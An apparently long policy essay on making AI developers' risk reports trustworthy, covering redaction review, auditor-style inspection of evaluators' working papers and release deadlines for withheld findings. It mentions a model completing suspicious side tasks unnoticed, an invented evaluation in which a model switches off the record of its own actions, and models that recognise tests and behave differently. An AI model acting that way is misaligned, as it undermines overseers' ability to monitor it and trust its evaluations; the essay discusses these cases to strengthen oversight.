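METR's March review had a more serious limit. Anthropic had privately answered more than two dozen questions, and its report left out some of those answers entirely, without even a blacked-out passage to mark them. METR said it had not reviewed whether each omission was appropriate.

The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. The private answers came up repeatedly in its detailed criticisms:

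- Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. A basic human check suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest.
- Anthropic had reported that the model was much better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR worried slightly less about the model as a result, but slightly more about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.
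- Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the earlier model's good record to be reassuring. After learning privately what had changed in scale and training, METR thought the differences might be too large for that.

Readers know about these points because METR included them in its review. METR reworded the last point during Anthropic's check of the text so that it revealed less about the changes. If METR had reviewed only the five blacked-out passages, it would have reported that the redactions were mostly fine, and readers would have missed some of its most useful criticisms.

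A developer can easily exploit this limit by leaving an awkward result out of the full version instead of redacting it, because the reviewer's four questions then don't apply to it. Doing so also helps the developer avoid a compulsory review. Anthropic must hold one whenever a report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. A report with no redactions could leave readers just as badly informed without meeting that definition. Anthropic would then have to hold a review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the shareholders that helps choose the company's directors, asked for one.

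Reviewers could answer a fifth question about whether they learned anything in private that readers would need but the report doesn't mention at all. They could often name the topic without giving details, for example by answering "yes, about the scan of training environments." This would still depend on the developer answering the reviewer's questions honestly and on the reviewer knowing what to ask.

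Reviewers can sometimes find an omission by reading other public documents. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 staff surveyed believed the model could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR checked this against the system card, which showed that five of the 16 had originally thought it likely or already possible, and that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. The report left this out without marking a redaction. The follow-up may have cleared up a misunderstanding, but METR thought it could also have pressured them.

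### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced a harder version of this problem in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely passes from person to person, but it had killed more than half the people known to have caught it. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

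The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read both manuscripts in full. The board unanimously recommended publishing the main conclusions but removing the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. It feared that someone could use the details to start a pandemic. The government announced this advice in December 2011 and said it was working on a system to give the details to scientists and health officials who needed them. *Science* said its response would depend heavily on a written plan for sharing them.

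Nobody found a workable system for sharing the redacted details with vetted scientists. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in Geneva in February 2012 saw no quick way to settle who would hold the details, who would decide which scientists qualified, and how countries with outbreaks would get the information in time. American law made sharing harder because export rules exempt openly published research, so restricting the methods could have meant that foreign recipients needed licences. People might also have been able to use the Freedom of Information Act to request documents the government held. The Geneva group preferred that both papers be published in full after a delay.

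In late March the board read revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to misuse the research, and that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains. Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

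Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed full publication of Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to produce its outcome. The National Institutes of Health ran the board and had funded both teams. Osterholm was on the losing side, and the new information about the ferrets was a good reason to reconsider. But his complaint identifies a real risk that cleared experts will reach a skewed verdict if an interested party decides what they hear.

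The system that failed was meant to distribute the methods to many scientists around the world who wanted to use them. A redaction review only needs a small group to read the papers in confidence and publish a judgement, which a small group did without trouble in the flu case. But AI researchers who wanted to repeat a withheld experiment would face the same obstacles as the flu scientists. The reversal also suggests that reviewers should date their verdicts and say what might change them, because a redaction that looks necessary in December may no longer look necessary in March.

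### Choosing, clearing and paying the reviewer

Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, unlike Fouchier and Kawaoka, who didn't choose the board that read their papers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer, though they still draw up the list of candidates.

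Anthropic requires reviewers to know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. These minimum rules don't cover job offers, which Bak-Coleman raised as a problem with METR's November assessment.

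The company also looks for reviewers with reasons to be candid. Its example of whom to avoid is teams that rely "entirely" on repeat work from AI developers for their income and standing. That standard is generous, since a consultancy that earned 90% of its income from AI developers could arguably still qualify as a reviewer.

METR takes no payment for these reviews, so its income is less of a worry, but it does need access. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic in September 2026. Less than a month later it published a review of part of the company's August risk report. Nothing suggests that METR went easy on Anthropic, and its May review called the company's evidence inadequate. But almost nobody outside the two organisations can read the redacted passages and check whether METR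 was too lenient about them.

A reviewer that never tests models would have less to lose by objecting. Retired researchers, academics or national laboratory staff might qualify, though they would know less about how the companies work. If reviewers need paying, developers could contribute to a common fund, and a regulator could choose the reviewer and set the fee. A developer that disliked a verdict then couldn't withhold the money or hire a different reviewer.

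Clearance can range from an organisation's own checks to official security clearance. METR runs background and reference checks on new staff and trains each of them individually, using mock questioning to practise deflecting sensitive questions. It allows access to most of its systems only from approved devices and has outside experts advise on its security. These measures seem reasonable for trade secrets. For instructions on making a pathogen, a developer or government could fairly insist on official security clearance, which would take time and exclude many foreign experts.

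### One reviewer or several

A single reviewer is quicker than a panel and creates fewer opportunities for leaks, but can be wrong or timid without anyone noticing. How much a panel helps depends on what its members are allowed to publish. Suppose each reviewer fails to object to 30% of unjustified redactions and wrongly objects to 10% of justified ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| | Unjustified cuts that draw no public objection | Justified cuts that draw one |
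|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 10% |
| Three reviewers who publish only the majority view | 22% | 3% |
| Three reviewers who may each publish a dissent | 3% | 27% |

A panel that issues only a joint verdict mostly reduces false alarms. To catch nearly all unjustified redactions, it has to let individual members object publicly, and some of those objections will be mistaken. Publishing the votes helps readers judge the objections, because they can give a 2 to 1 vote against a redaction more weight than a lone dissent. The bird flu board's 12 to 6 vote showed the public that a third of the voting members still had doubts about Fouchier's paper, which a recommendation to publish without the vote count would have hidden.

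The figures get much worse if the reviewers' mistakes aren't independent. If all three test models for a living and fear losing the same developer's goodwill, they may all stay silent about the same redaction, and the panel will be little better than one reviewer. Ideally, the panel would include at least one member who needs nothing from the developer.

Several reviewers don't always form a panel, since each may read different sections. Anthropic must show every section of a risk report to at least one reviewer, but it may divide the sections among reviewers by expertise. A biologist might read the chapter on pathogens and a security specialist the one on sabotage. Each section would then have only one outside reader, and perhaps nobody outside the company would read the whole report.

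Reviewers who dissent must also be allowed to publish. The policy bars reviewers from disclosing confidential information but otherwise leaves them free to publish, even about Anthropic's conduct during the review. In practice, Anthropic has been more restrictive. It could have vetoed publication of METR's review in March 2026 and of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues in October, three months after this version of the policy took effect. The October review was lightweight, so the policy's terms for a full external review may not have applied. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the March review that it was under way, so a veto would probably have attracted attention. METR said that in future it wanted Anthropic to control only redactions.

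A panel could publish one line for each redaction, giving the vote and a reason from a fixed list, such as "the stated reason doesn't apply" or "a summary would be safe". If members agreed on the wording of these reasons before reading any of the material, the developer would have little to object to afterwards.

### Cotra's case for public evidence

However good the reviewer is, the public has to take the verdict on trust. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) argues that this is the wrong goal while the science is so young. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this are mostly too vague for anyone to verify. An evaluator's overall judgement therefore rests on many debatable choices. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that outside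 scientists can interpret it themselves and have to trust only that the evaluators aren't lying.

One argument for making evaluators publish their evidence and methods is that other scientists can then spot weak work, and a company gains less by hiring someone lenient. When an evaluator reports only a verdict, outsiders can't easily tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one. Cotra also expects public evidence to help companies copy each other's safety practices, and to bring in scientists who would suffer from a disaster but have less to gain from faster progress.

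Anthropic replied in October that some evidence is too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make full transparency impossible. She cites METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as a fairly successful example, although the report included only an appendix on methods and not the prompts or code. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, fell much further short of full transparency because of the company's redactions.

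The two sides disagree most about evidence that rivals could use. Cotra wants companies to learn enough from each other's reports to reproduce their safety measures, while Anthropic said it made the November redactions to avoid speeding up other developers. A company can serve both aims by describing how it monitors its agents, if the description doesn't help anyone evade the monitoring. But the aims conflict over details of data filtering and training, which Anthropic redacted in 2025, because those details could help another company make a model safer or more capable.

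Cotra's argument is therefore a good reason to publish everything that is safe to publish before asking anyone to review the rest. The public part also gives readers some way to judge the reviewer. Anyone can compare METR's criticism of the 16-person survey with Anthropic's system card and see that METR read carefully and was willing to embarrass the company. That makes its verdict on the five hidden passages more believable, though a reviewer could still be more lenient about material that outsiders can't check.

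## Inspection of evaluators' working papers

A vetted reviewer can judge the paragraphs cut from a finished report, but not findings that the evaluator dropped before finishing it. Traces of those findings may survive in the evaluator's *working papers*, its records of the evaluation, such as test logs, transcripts, drafts and correspondence with the developer. An inspector who reads these papers can check published conclusions against the evidence behind them.

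American financial auditors have worked under this kind of inspection for more than twenty years. Listed companies hire an accounting firm to check their accounts, but investors see little more than the firm's signed opinion. By the time the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after years of misstated profits, staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded large quantities of Enron papers. Audit firms mostly reviewed one another at the time, and in January 2002 Andersen announced that it had passed a recent review by Deloitte.

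Congress responded that July with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act made it a crime to destroy audit records and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years otherwise.

### The audit file

Auditors follow the PCAOB's documentation standard, *AS 1215*, a revised version of which takes effect on December 15, 2026. Its basic requirement is that "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" can work out from the file what the team did, when, what it found and what it concluded. The file must also identify who did the work and who reviewed it.

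Several of the standard's other rules would help against omissions in AI reports:

- Auditors must keep information about significant issues that contradicts their final conclusion, and record what they did about it.
- They must document disagreements about important conclusions and how the team settled them. A team member who still disagrees should write that down.
- They must list every significant finding in one summary document.
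- If the file doesn't show that they did some part of the work, their own spoken explanation isn't enough to prove that they did.

Auditors must keep their working papers for seven years, even if they never issue a report or can't finish the audit. They therefore still have to keep the papers if a company ends the audit early.

Auditors must complete the audit file within 14 days of the report's release. After that, nobody may delete anything, and anyone who adds a document must record the date, their name and the reason. The deadline used to be 45 days, according to the PCAOB's notice in the Federal Register (2024). Bramwell explained in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the shorter period leaves less opportunity to alter files improperly.

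### Inspection reports and the 12-month rule

PCAOB inspectors choose a sample of a firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky, then read the files and question the staff. The public part of their report describes the faults they found in individual audits, without naming the audited companies. The PCAOB publishes criticisms of the firm's general quality controls, such as how it supervises its partners, only if the firm fails to fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

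The board first did this to one of the four largest firms in October 2011, when it released criticisms of Deloitte from a report dated May 2008. Investors had relied on Deloitte's audits for more than three years without knowing about these criticisms. The rule gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but it keeps useful information from the public. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found that companies choosing an auditor didn't seem to find PCAOB reports informative. They suggested that the public knew less about audit firms than it had under peer review, when reports disclosed weaknesses in quality control.

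Twelve months would be too long to keep problems with an AI evaluator's controls confidential. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 in about seven months of 2026, so an evaluator with poor controls could report on two or three generations of models before anyone outside heard about the problem. A limit of 60 or 90 days would be more sensible.

In 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor had signed without enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. The accounts may still have been right, and the figures probably overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors look for risky ones. Still, investors who read only the signed opinions could not have told which ones lacked support.

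### Evidence that inspection works

Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, which gave researchers a comparison group. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that, among auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, those the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The differences appeared only after the inspectors gained access, which makes it less likely that these auditors were already better.

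Inspection also seems to drive out weak firms. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that these firms had been worse on average than those that stayed. Their former clients' next auditors were more likely to warn that the company might not survive. But the act changed many things at once, so the exits can't all be attributed to inspection.

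The best experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. The factories chose and paid these auditors, much as AI developers choose their evaluators. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under a new system. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and sent technicians to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

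Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment can't separate the effect of the repeat measurements from the effect of changing who chose and paid the auditors. An AI inspectorate that let developers choose and pay their evaluators might therefore achieve less.

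### KPMG and the stolen lists

Inspection is much less effective when the firm knows which files the inspectors will open. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB. He brought confidential documents, including a list of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, later leaked the lists for 2016 and 2017.

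KPMG received the 2016 list of audits to be inspected after it had signed those audits but before the 45-day deadline for closing the files. Staff secretly reviewed the listed audits again and improved the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. With a 14-day deadline, KPMG would probably have closed most of those files before it received the list.

The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner learned of the leak and reported it, and the firm told the authorities. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff on training exams. A jury convicted Wada and a senior KPMG partner of fraud. Their convictions were later thrown out because an appeals court ruled in another case that confidential government information of this kind was not "property" under the fraud laws.

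Lists of the files chosen for inspection could leak to AI evaluators, because a small number of specialists move between evaluators, government institutes and developers. An inspectorate could choose the files only a day or two before each visit, and make inspectors wait a year or more before joining an organisation they have inspected. Evaluators could also publish a hash of each complete file on the day they close it, so that an evaluator that obtained the list couldn't improve its papers unnoticed.

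### A file for forty hacking exercises

An AI evaluator's file would need different contents from an auditor's.

| Record | What an inspector can check with it |
|---|---|
| Test plan, dated before the first run | Whether the evaluator dropped a test or moved a threshold after seeing results |
| Automatic log of every run, including failed and abandoned ones | Whether the totals in the report leave any runs out |
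| Full transcripts | Whether the model did something that the report doesn't mention |
| Researchers' first notes, with a grade for each issue | Whether the published wording is milder than their first assessment |
| Every draft that left the team | When each change of wording happened |
| The developer's comments and a note of every call | Whether a change followed new evidence or only a request |

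In one version of the invented evaluation, the published report concludes that the developer would probably notice misuse, because its monitoring caught the model in all 34 hacking exercises. The inspector starts from that sentence and works backwards:

1. The summary of findings leads to a results table with 34 runs, but the test plan called for 40.
2. The run log lists all 40, with six marked "excluded, faulty test machine".
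3. The machine's own error records show no fault during those six runs. A researcher remembers that someone from the developer explained the fault on a call.

The inspector also works forwards from the raw results, as auditors do when they look for items missing from a company's accounts. She picks run 23 from the log and reads the transcript, in which the model switches off the record of its own actions. The first draft described this and graded it "significant". The only message from the developer between the first and second drafts reads "Changes as discussed." In the second draft, the finding became a "minor" footnote about incomplete logs, and the published report doesn't mention it.

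Working backwards from the report to the working papers, the inspector found a conclusion with weaker support than the report claimed. She also worked forwards from the papers and found a result that the report omitted. The drafts show that the evaluator softened this result before removing it. The inspector can report that the evaluator downgraded an issue but recorded no new evidence, without having to decide how dangerous the model is.

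The inspector can't learn what anyone said on the call. If inspectors applied the audit rule on spoken explanations, they could treat the missing reason as a fault even without proof that the developer applied pressure. The evaluator could also require staff to write a short note of each call the same day. A developer can get around both rules by calling before a researcher has graded anything. The file would then contain six excluded runs and one plausible reason, and only an inspector who opened a transcript would suspect anything. If the developer talked the evaluator out of running a test at all, there might be no plan, transcript or draft to find. Separate interviews with the researchers might uncover this, but they would depend on the researchers' memories and candour.

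The number of reports that inspectors check matters a lot. If an evaluator publishes ten reports a year and softens one of them like this, an inspector who picks three reports and reads ten random transcripts from each has about a 25% chance of reading one of the six. If she checks all ten reports the same way, the chance is about 85%. Checking every report is realistic because evaluators publish so few.

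### Illinois and the White House Accord

From 2028, Illinois's AI safety act will require annual audits by independent auditors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, explains that these auditors need technical expertise in AI safety and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The auditors must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain each failure and recommend improvements. According to Cooley (2026), they must also be free of specified conflicts of interest.

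Neither law firm describes any body that would inspect the auditors or their papers. The attorney general can seek penalties from the developer, not the auditor, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An auditor who omits an awkward finding would therefore seemingly risk little under the act. Because developers can restrict copying, the auditor's file might also contain little of the original evidence.

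An inspector can partly check working papers that contain no copies of the evidence if they record exactly which items the auditor examined. Under the PCAOB's standard, for example, an auditor who checks every 40th invoice, starting with number 452, can record that rule instead of copying each invoice. An AI auditor could record the identifying number and hash of every transcript it read. An inspector would then need the right to see the originals at the developer's office.

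Illinois could still fill the gap before the first audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 date gives the field about a year and a half to build auditing expertise. The federal government could also replace the state rule with its own, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* notes that Illinois accepts compliance with a federal standard only if the audits that standard requires are at least as rigorous as the state's.

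The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies sooner but is voluntary. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page document on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

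According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

The accord has no equivalent of the PCAOB. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI assurance, complained that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants assessors to face independent quality review (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Another professional auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market also protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both have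 a commercial interest in rules that favour established firms, but the problem they describe is real, because a developer that can't tell good audits from bad ones, or doesn't want to, may well buy the cheaper one.

Anthropic cited its pledge under the accord when it announced its work with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. The three presumably keep quite different records, and the accord would not require them to keep the same ones.

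### Licences and standards

Members of Congress have proposed licensing auditors. In June 2026 a bipartisan group released *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that works on AI testing and standards, to certify "independent verification organizations". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed one. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan later turned part of the draft into *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). In its July version, licensed organisations would assess whether a developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring were adequate.

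The Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill because it expects a market of licensed verifiers to attract former AI company engineers and people from the insurance industry. That could ease the shortage of experts, although former employees may still own shares in the companies they would audit. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

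A regulator checks whether an organisation is competent before licensing it, while an inspector checks what it did on a particular job. Arthur Andersen was fully qualified when it audited Enron. Licences are still useful to inspectors, who need a way to punish bad work, because the threat of losing one would be a strong deterrent for an evaluator with few other sources of income.

Technical standards are less developed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, concluded that the blueprint's third-party audits depend on methods that don't yet exist. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard mainly covers access and independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", from short audits of a single system to continuous checks that could withstand deception by the developer.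 The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has joined with the company AIUC to combine ordinary reviews of a firm's controls with technical tests of AI agents, which Desai says they will repeat every quarter.

Experts could agree now on a documentation standard under which evaluators should log every run and keep every draft, while they may argue for years about how to measure whether a model could escape human control. An inspector can establish that runs are missing even if experts disagree about how to interpret them.

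### Who would inspect

Evaluators could inspect each other, perhaps through the AI Evaluator Forum. This would be cheap, and the inspectors would understand the work. But the clean peer review that Andersen received from another audit firm is a bad precedent. AI evaluators are also a much smaller group than audit firms, and they often collaborate and may later need a favourable review from each other.

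Government institutes have the expertise but also have conflicts of interest. UK AISI evaluates models and helps fund METR, so it would be inspecting an organisation it supports. An Illinois agency would be more detached but would have to hire nearly all its experts. A new board that only set record-keeping rules and inspected evaluators would avoid most of these conflicts. Developers could pay for it through a levy, as listed companies pay for most of the PCAOB's costs.

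Such a board can still come under political pressure, as the PCAOB recently has. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its duties to the SEC, but Senate rules kept the measure out of the final budget bill. SEC chairman Paul Atkins pushed out the board's head, Erica Williams, that July, as Ho reported in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the accounting firm Ernst & Young. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* reported that people expected the new leaders to reflect the audit profession's views more closely.

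The board has kept its powers to set standards, inspect and punish, though the SEC must approve its rules and budget. Logothetis wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to find risky audits, which might let the board inspect more of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). An AI inspectorate should be wary of copying this, because an evaluator that had softened a report to please a developer would be unlikely to flag that report as risky.

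### Costs and dangerous transcripts

The levy for the PCAOB is $306.0 million in 2026, down 18.4% from the previous year, as Thomson Reuters reported in *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*. Inspecting AI evaluators would cost far less because there are so few evaluations. If evaluators wrote 30 reports a year and each inspection took 40 working days, five or six inspectors could cover them all. At $400,000 per inspector, including overheads, this would cost a little over $2 million a year. Evaluators would also spend time on record-keeping, which would be a bigger burden for a group of five researchers than for a large firm such as Accenture.

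Stored transcripts are a more serious problem. One of the 40 hacking exercises includes working instructions for attacking common office software, and a seven-year rule would keep them on the evaluator's computers long after the project ended. Inspectors could read such files in the evaluator's secure room and take away only their notes, so that there is no second copy. The retention period could also depend on the subject. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw become much less dangerous once most users have installed the fix, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous. For those, the evaluator might delete the dangerous passages after an early inspection and keep the rest with a hash of the original. Nobody could check the deleted passages again, so the inspector would have to record what they contained and how they affected the conclusions.

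Developers' contracts with evaluators would have to allow working papers to be kept and inspected. A clause requiring the evaluator to delete everything when the work ends would leave nothing to inspect, so a law would need to override it.

### Paperwork and judgement

An inspector with a checklist might look at the six excluded runs, find a signed form for each and check nothing further. Evaluators would soon learn to produce good forms. Checklists would also go out of date quickly because, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

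Inspectors could rerun some of the tests, following the example of the repeat measurements in Gujarat. If the model switches off its log about 15% of the time, it would usually do so between 2 and 10 times in another 40 runs. The chance of seeing no cases would be about 1 in 670. An inspector who saw several more cases on a machine that worked properly would have good grounds to reject the evaluator's excuse. Rerunning the tests requires the developer to keep the tested version of the model available, which it may not want to do after releasing a newer one. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently the second time.

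To check whether an issue deserved to be called "significant" or "minor", which new runs can't settle, the inspector could give the evidence to two outside specialists who haven't read the report, ask each to grade the issue on METR's scale, and compare their grades with the published one. If both chose "significant" where the evaluator had chosen "minor", the evaluator would have to explain the difference. Because specialists often disagree about AI risk, one mismatch would prove little, and the inspector would have to look for a pattern across several reports.

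## Withholding with a release deadline

An inspector may find a missing result in an evaluator's files and still have no right to publish it. Most redactions have no end date, so a figure that was a trade secret in 2026 can stay hidden in 2030, when no rival would want it. A *release deadline* is a date after which the evaluator publishes what it withheld. Readers can then compare the redaction log with the withheld text.

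Software security researchers have long used such deadlines. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells the company that makes it (the *vendor*) privately and publishes the details later, so that the vendor has time to write a fix.

### Dates, conditions and defaults

Anyone who drafts a release deadline has to decide when the withholding period starts, how long it lasts, what can extend it, who grants an extension, and what happens if nobody acts.

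The countdown to release should start with an event that the party wanting secrecy can't postpone. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of software flaws to vendors, tells vendors that it aims to publish 45 days after first trying to contact them. A vendor therefore can't extend the deadline by not answering. An AI evaluator could start the countdown on the day it sends the developer a finding. If the countdown started when the report came out, the developer could hold everything back by delaying the report.

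A deadline can be a fixed date or a condition, such as "when the flaw is fixed". A condition follows the danger more closely, but the vendor controls when the fix appears, and it may never appear. Google's Project Zero is a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. According to Project Zero (2019), its researchers had let vendors set the timing for over a decade, and vendors took more than six months over many fixes and never fixed some flaws. A condition such as "when the developer retires the model" would have the same weakness. The PCAOB's 12-month rule has a different weakness, which is that an audit firm that fixes its problems in time keeps them secret permanently.

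A developer can keep information secret by doing nothing if publication requires its approval. Under a confidentiality clause that expires, it has to ask for more time and give a reason. Someone else, such as a vetted reviewer, should rule on that request, and any extension needs its own end date.

### Project Zero's 90 days

For years Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and published the details at the deadline if the flaw was still unfixed. Willis (2021) announced that it would wait another 30 days before publishing if the vendor fixed the flaw in time, so that users could install the fix. Vendors that were about to finish a fix could also get 14 days' grace. Project Zero added the grace period after cases such as a monthly update that was due two days after a deadline.

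Most vendors met these deadlines. By July 2025 Project Zero had counted 1,927 flaws since it introduced the grace period in 2015. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and 238 more during the grace period, and Project Zero published the other 60 with no fix available. It made larger exceptions in 10 of 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that it disclosed after 216 days.

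These figures don't show how fast vendors would have been without a deadline. Project Zero also reports that one vendor became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates, but it chose those examples itself. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides better evidence, using CERT/CC's records and a second database. It found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment, which would raise a 2% chance on a particular day to nearly 5%. However, the study measured the effect of publishing a flaw, and the threat of publication may have a weaker or stronger effect.

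Vendors object that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Project Zero used to answer that one flaw is rarely enough for an attack, and that turning a report into a working attack takes a lot of work. AI has weakened this answer by making that work faster. It has also made attackers more likely to find the same flaw themselves, so secrecy protects users less than it used to.

Project Zero has responded by shortening its deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on November 13 that the team would drop both the 30 extra days and the grace period. It now publishes 90 days after it reports a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero chose this gradual schedule as a compromise because vendors had warned that a sudden change would expose users while companies were still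 learning to work faster. Vendors also feared that companies would fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of worse ones, or stop trying to meet a deadline they considered hopeless.

The change also replaced a condition with a set date. Project Zero often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw counted as fixed. This became unmanageable once the team was finding several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year.

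### Announcing a flaw before describing it

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of early notices. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) mainly wanted the notices to alert companies that build the affected code into their own products, and conceded that some vendors would get unwelcome attention for flaws that only they could fix.

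The first list, in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), includes flaws in Microsoft Windows and in Dolby's Unified Decoder. An attacker learns almost nothing from the Windows entry, because Windows is huge and everyone assumes it has flaws. The Dolby entry narrows the search more, so even a notice this short can give an attacker a little useful information.

An evaluator could copy the format by listing each withheld passage with its release date. Anyone could then see whether a passage had been released by its date.

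Deadlines sometimes slip even when the organisation that set them is free to publish. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed its 90-day deadline without publication, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. It also cut the deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027.

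### The one-year rule for drug trials

American drug trials are a less encouraging example. Many sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, must post results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the primary completion date, when the last patient has the final check for the main outcome.

A sponsor can delay by certifying that it is seeking approval for the product. If the product has never been approved for any use, the National Library of Medicine, which runs the register, also accepts a certificate from a sponsor that plans to continue development and "may at a future date seek" approval. Sponsors can easily say this about almost any drug still in development. The delay can last up to two years from the date of the certificate, and sponsors can ask for more time for good cause.

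DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), checked the whole register in September 2019. Of 4,209 trials with results due, sponsors had reported 1,722 (40.9%) on time and 2,686 (63.8%) at all. The median delay was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows. These figures exclude 666 trials with certified delays, so the certificates don't explain the missed deadlines. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and the US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its trials on time. The FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by then, but the researchers found no record that it had imposed any.

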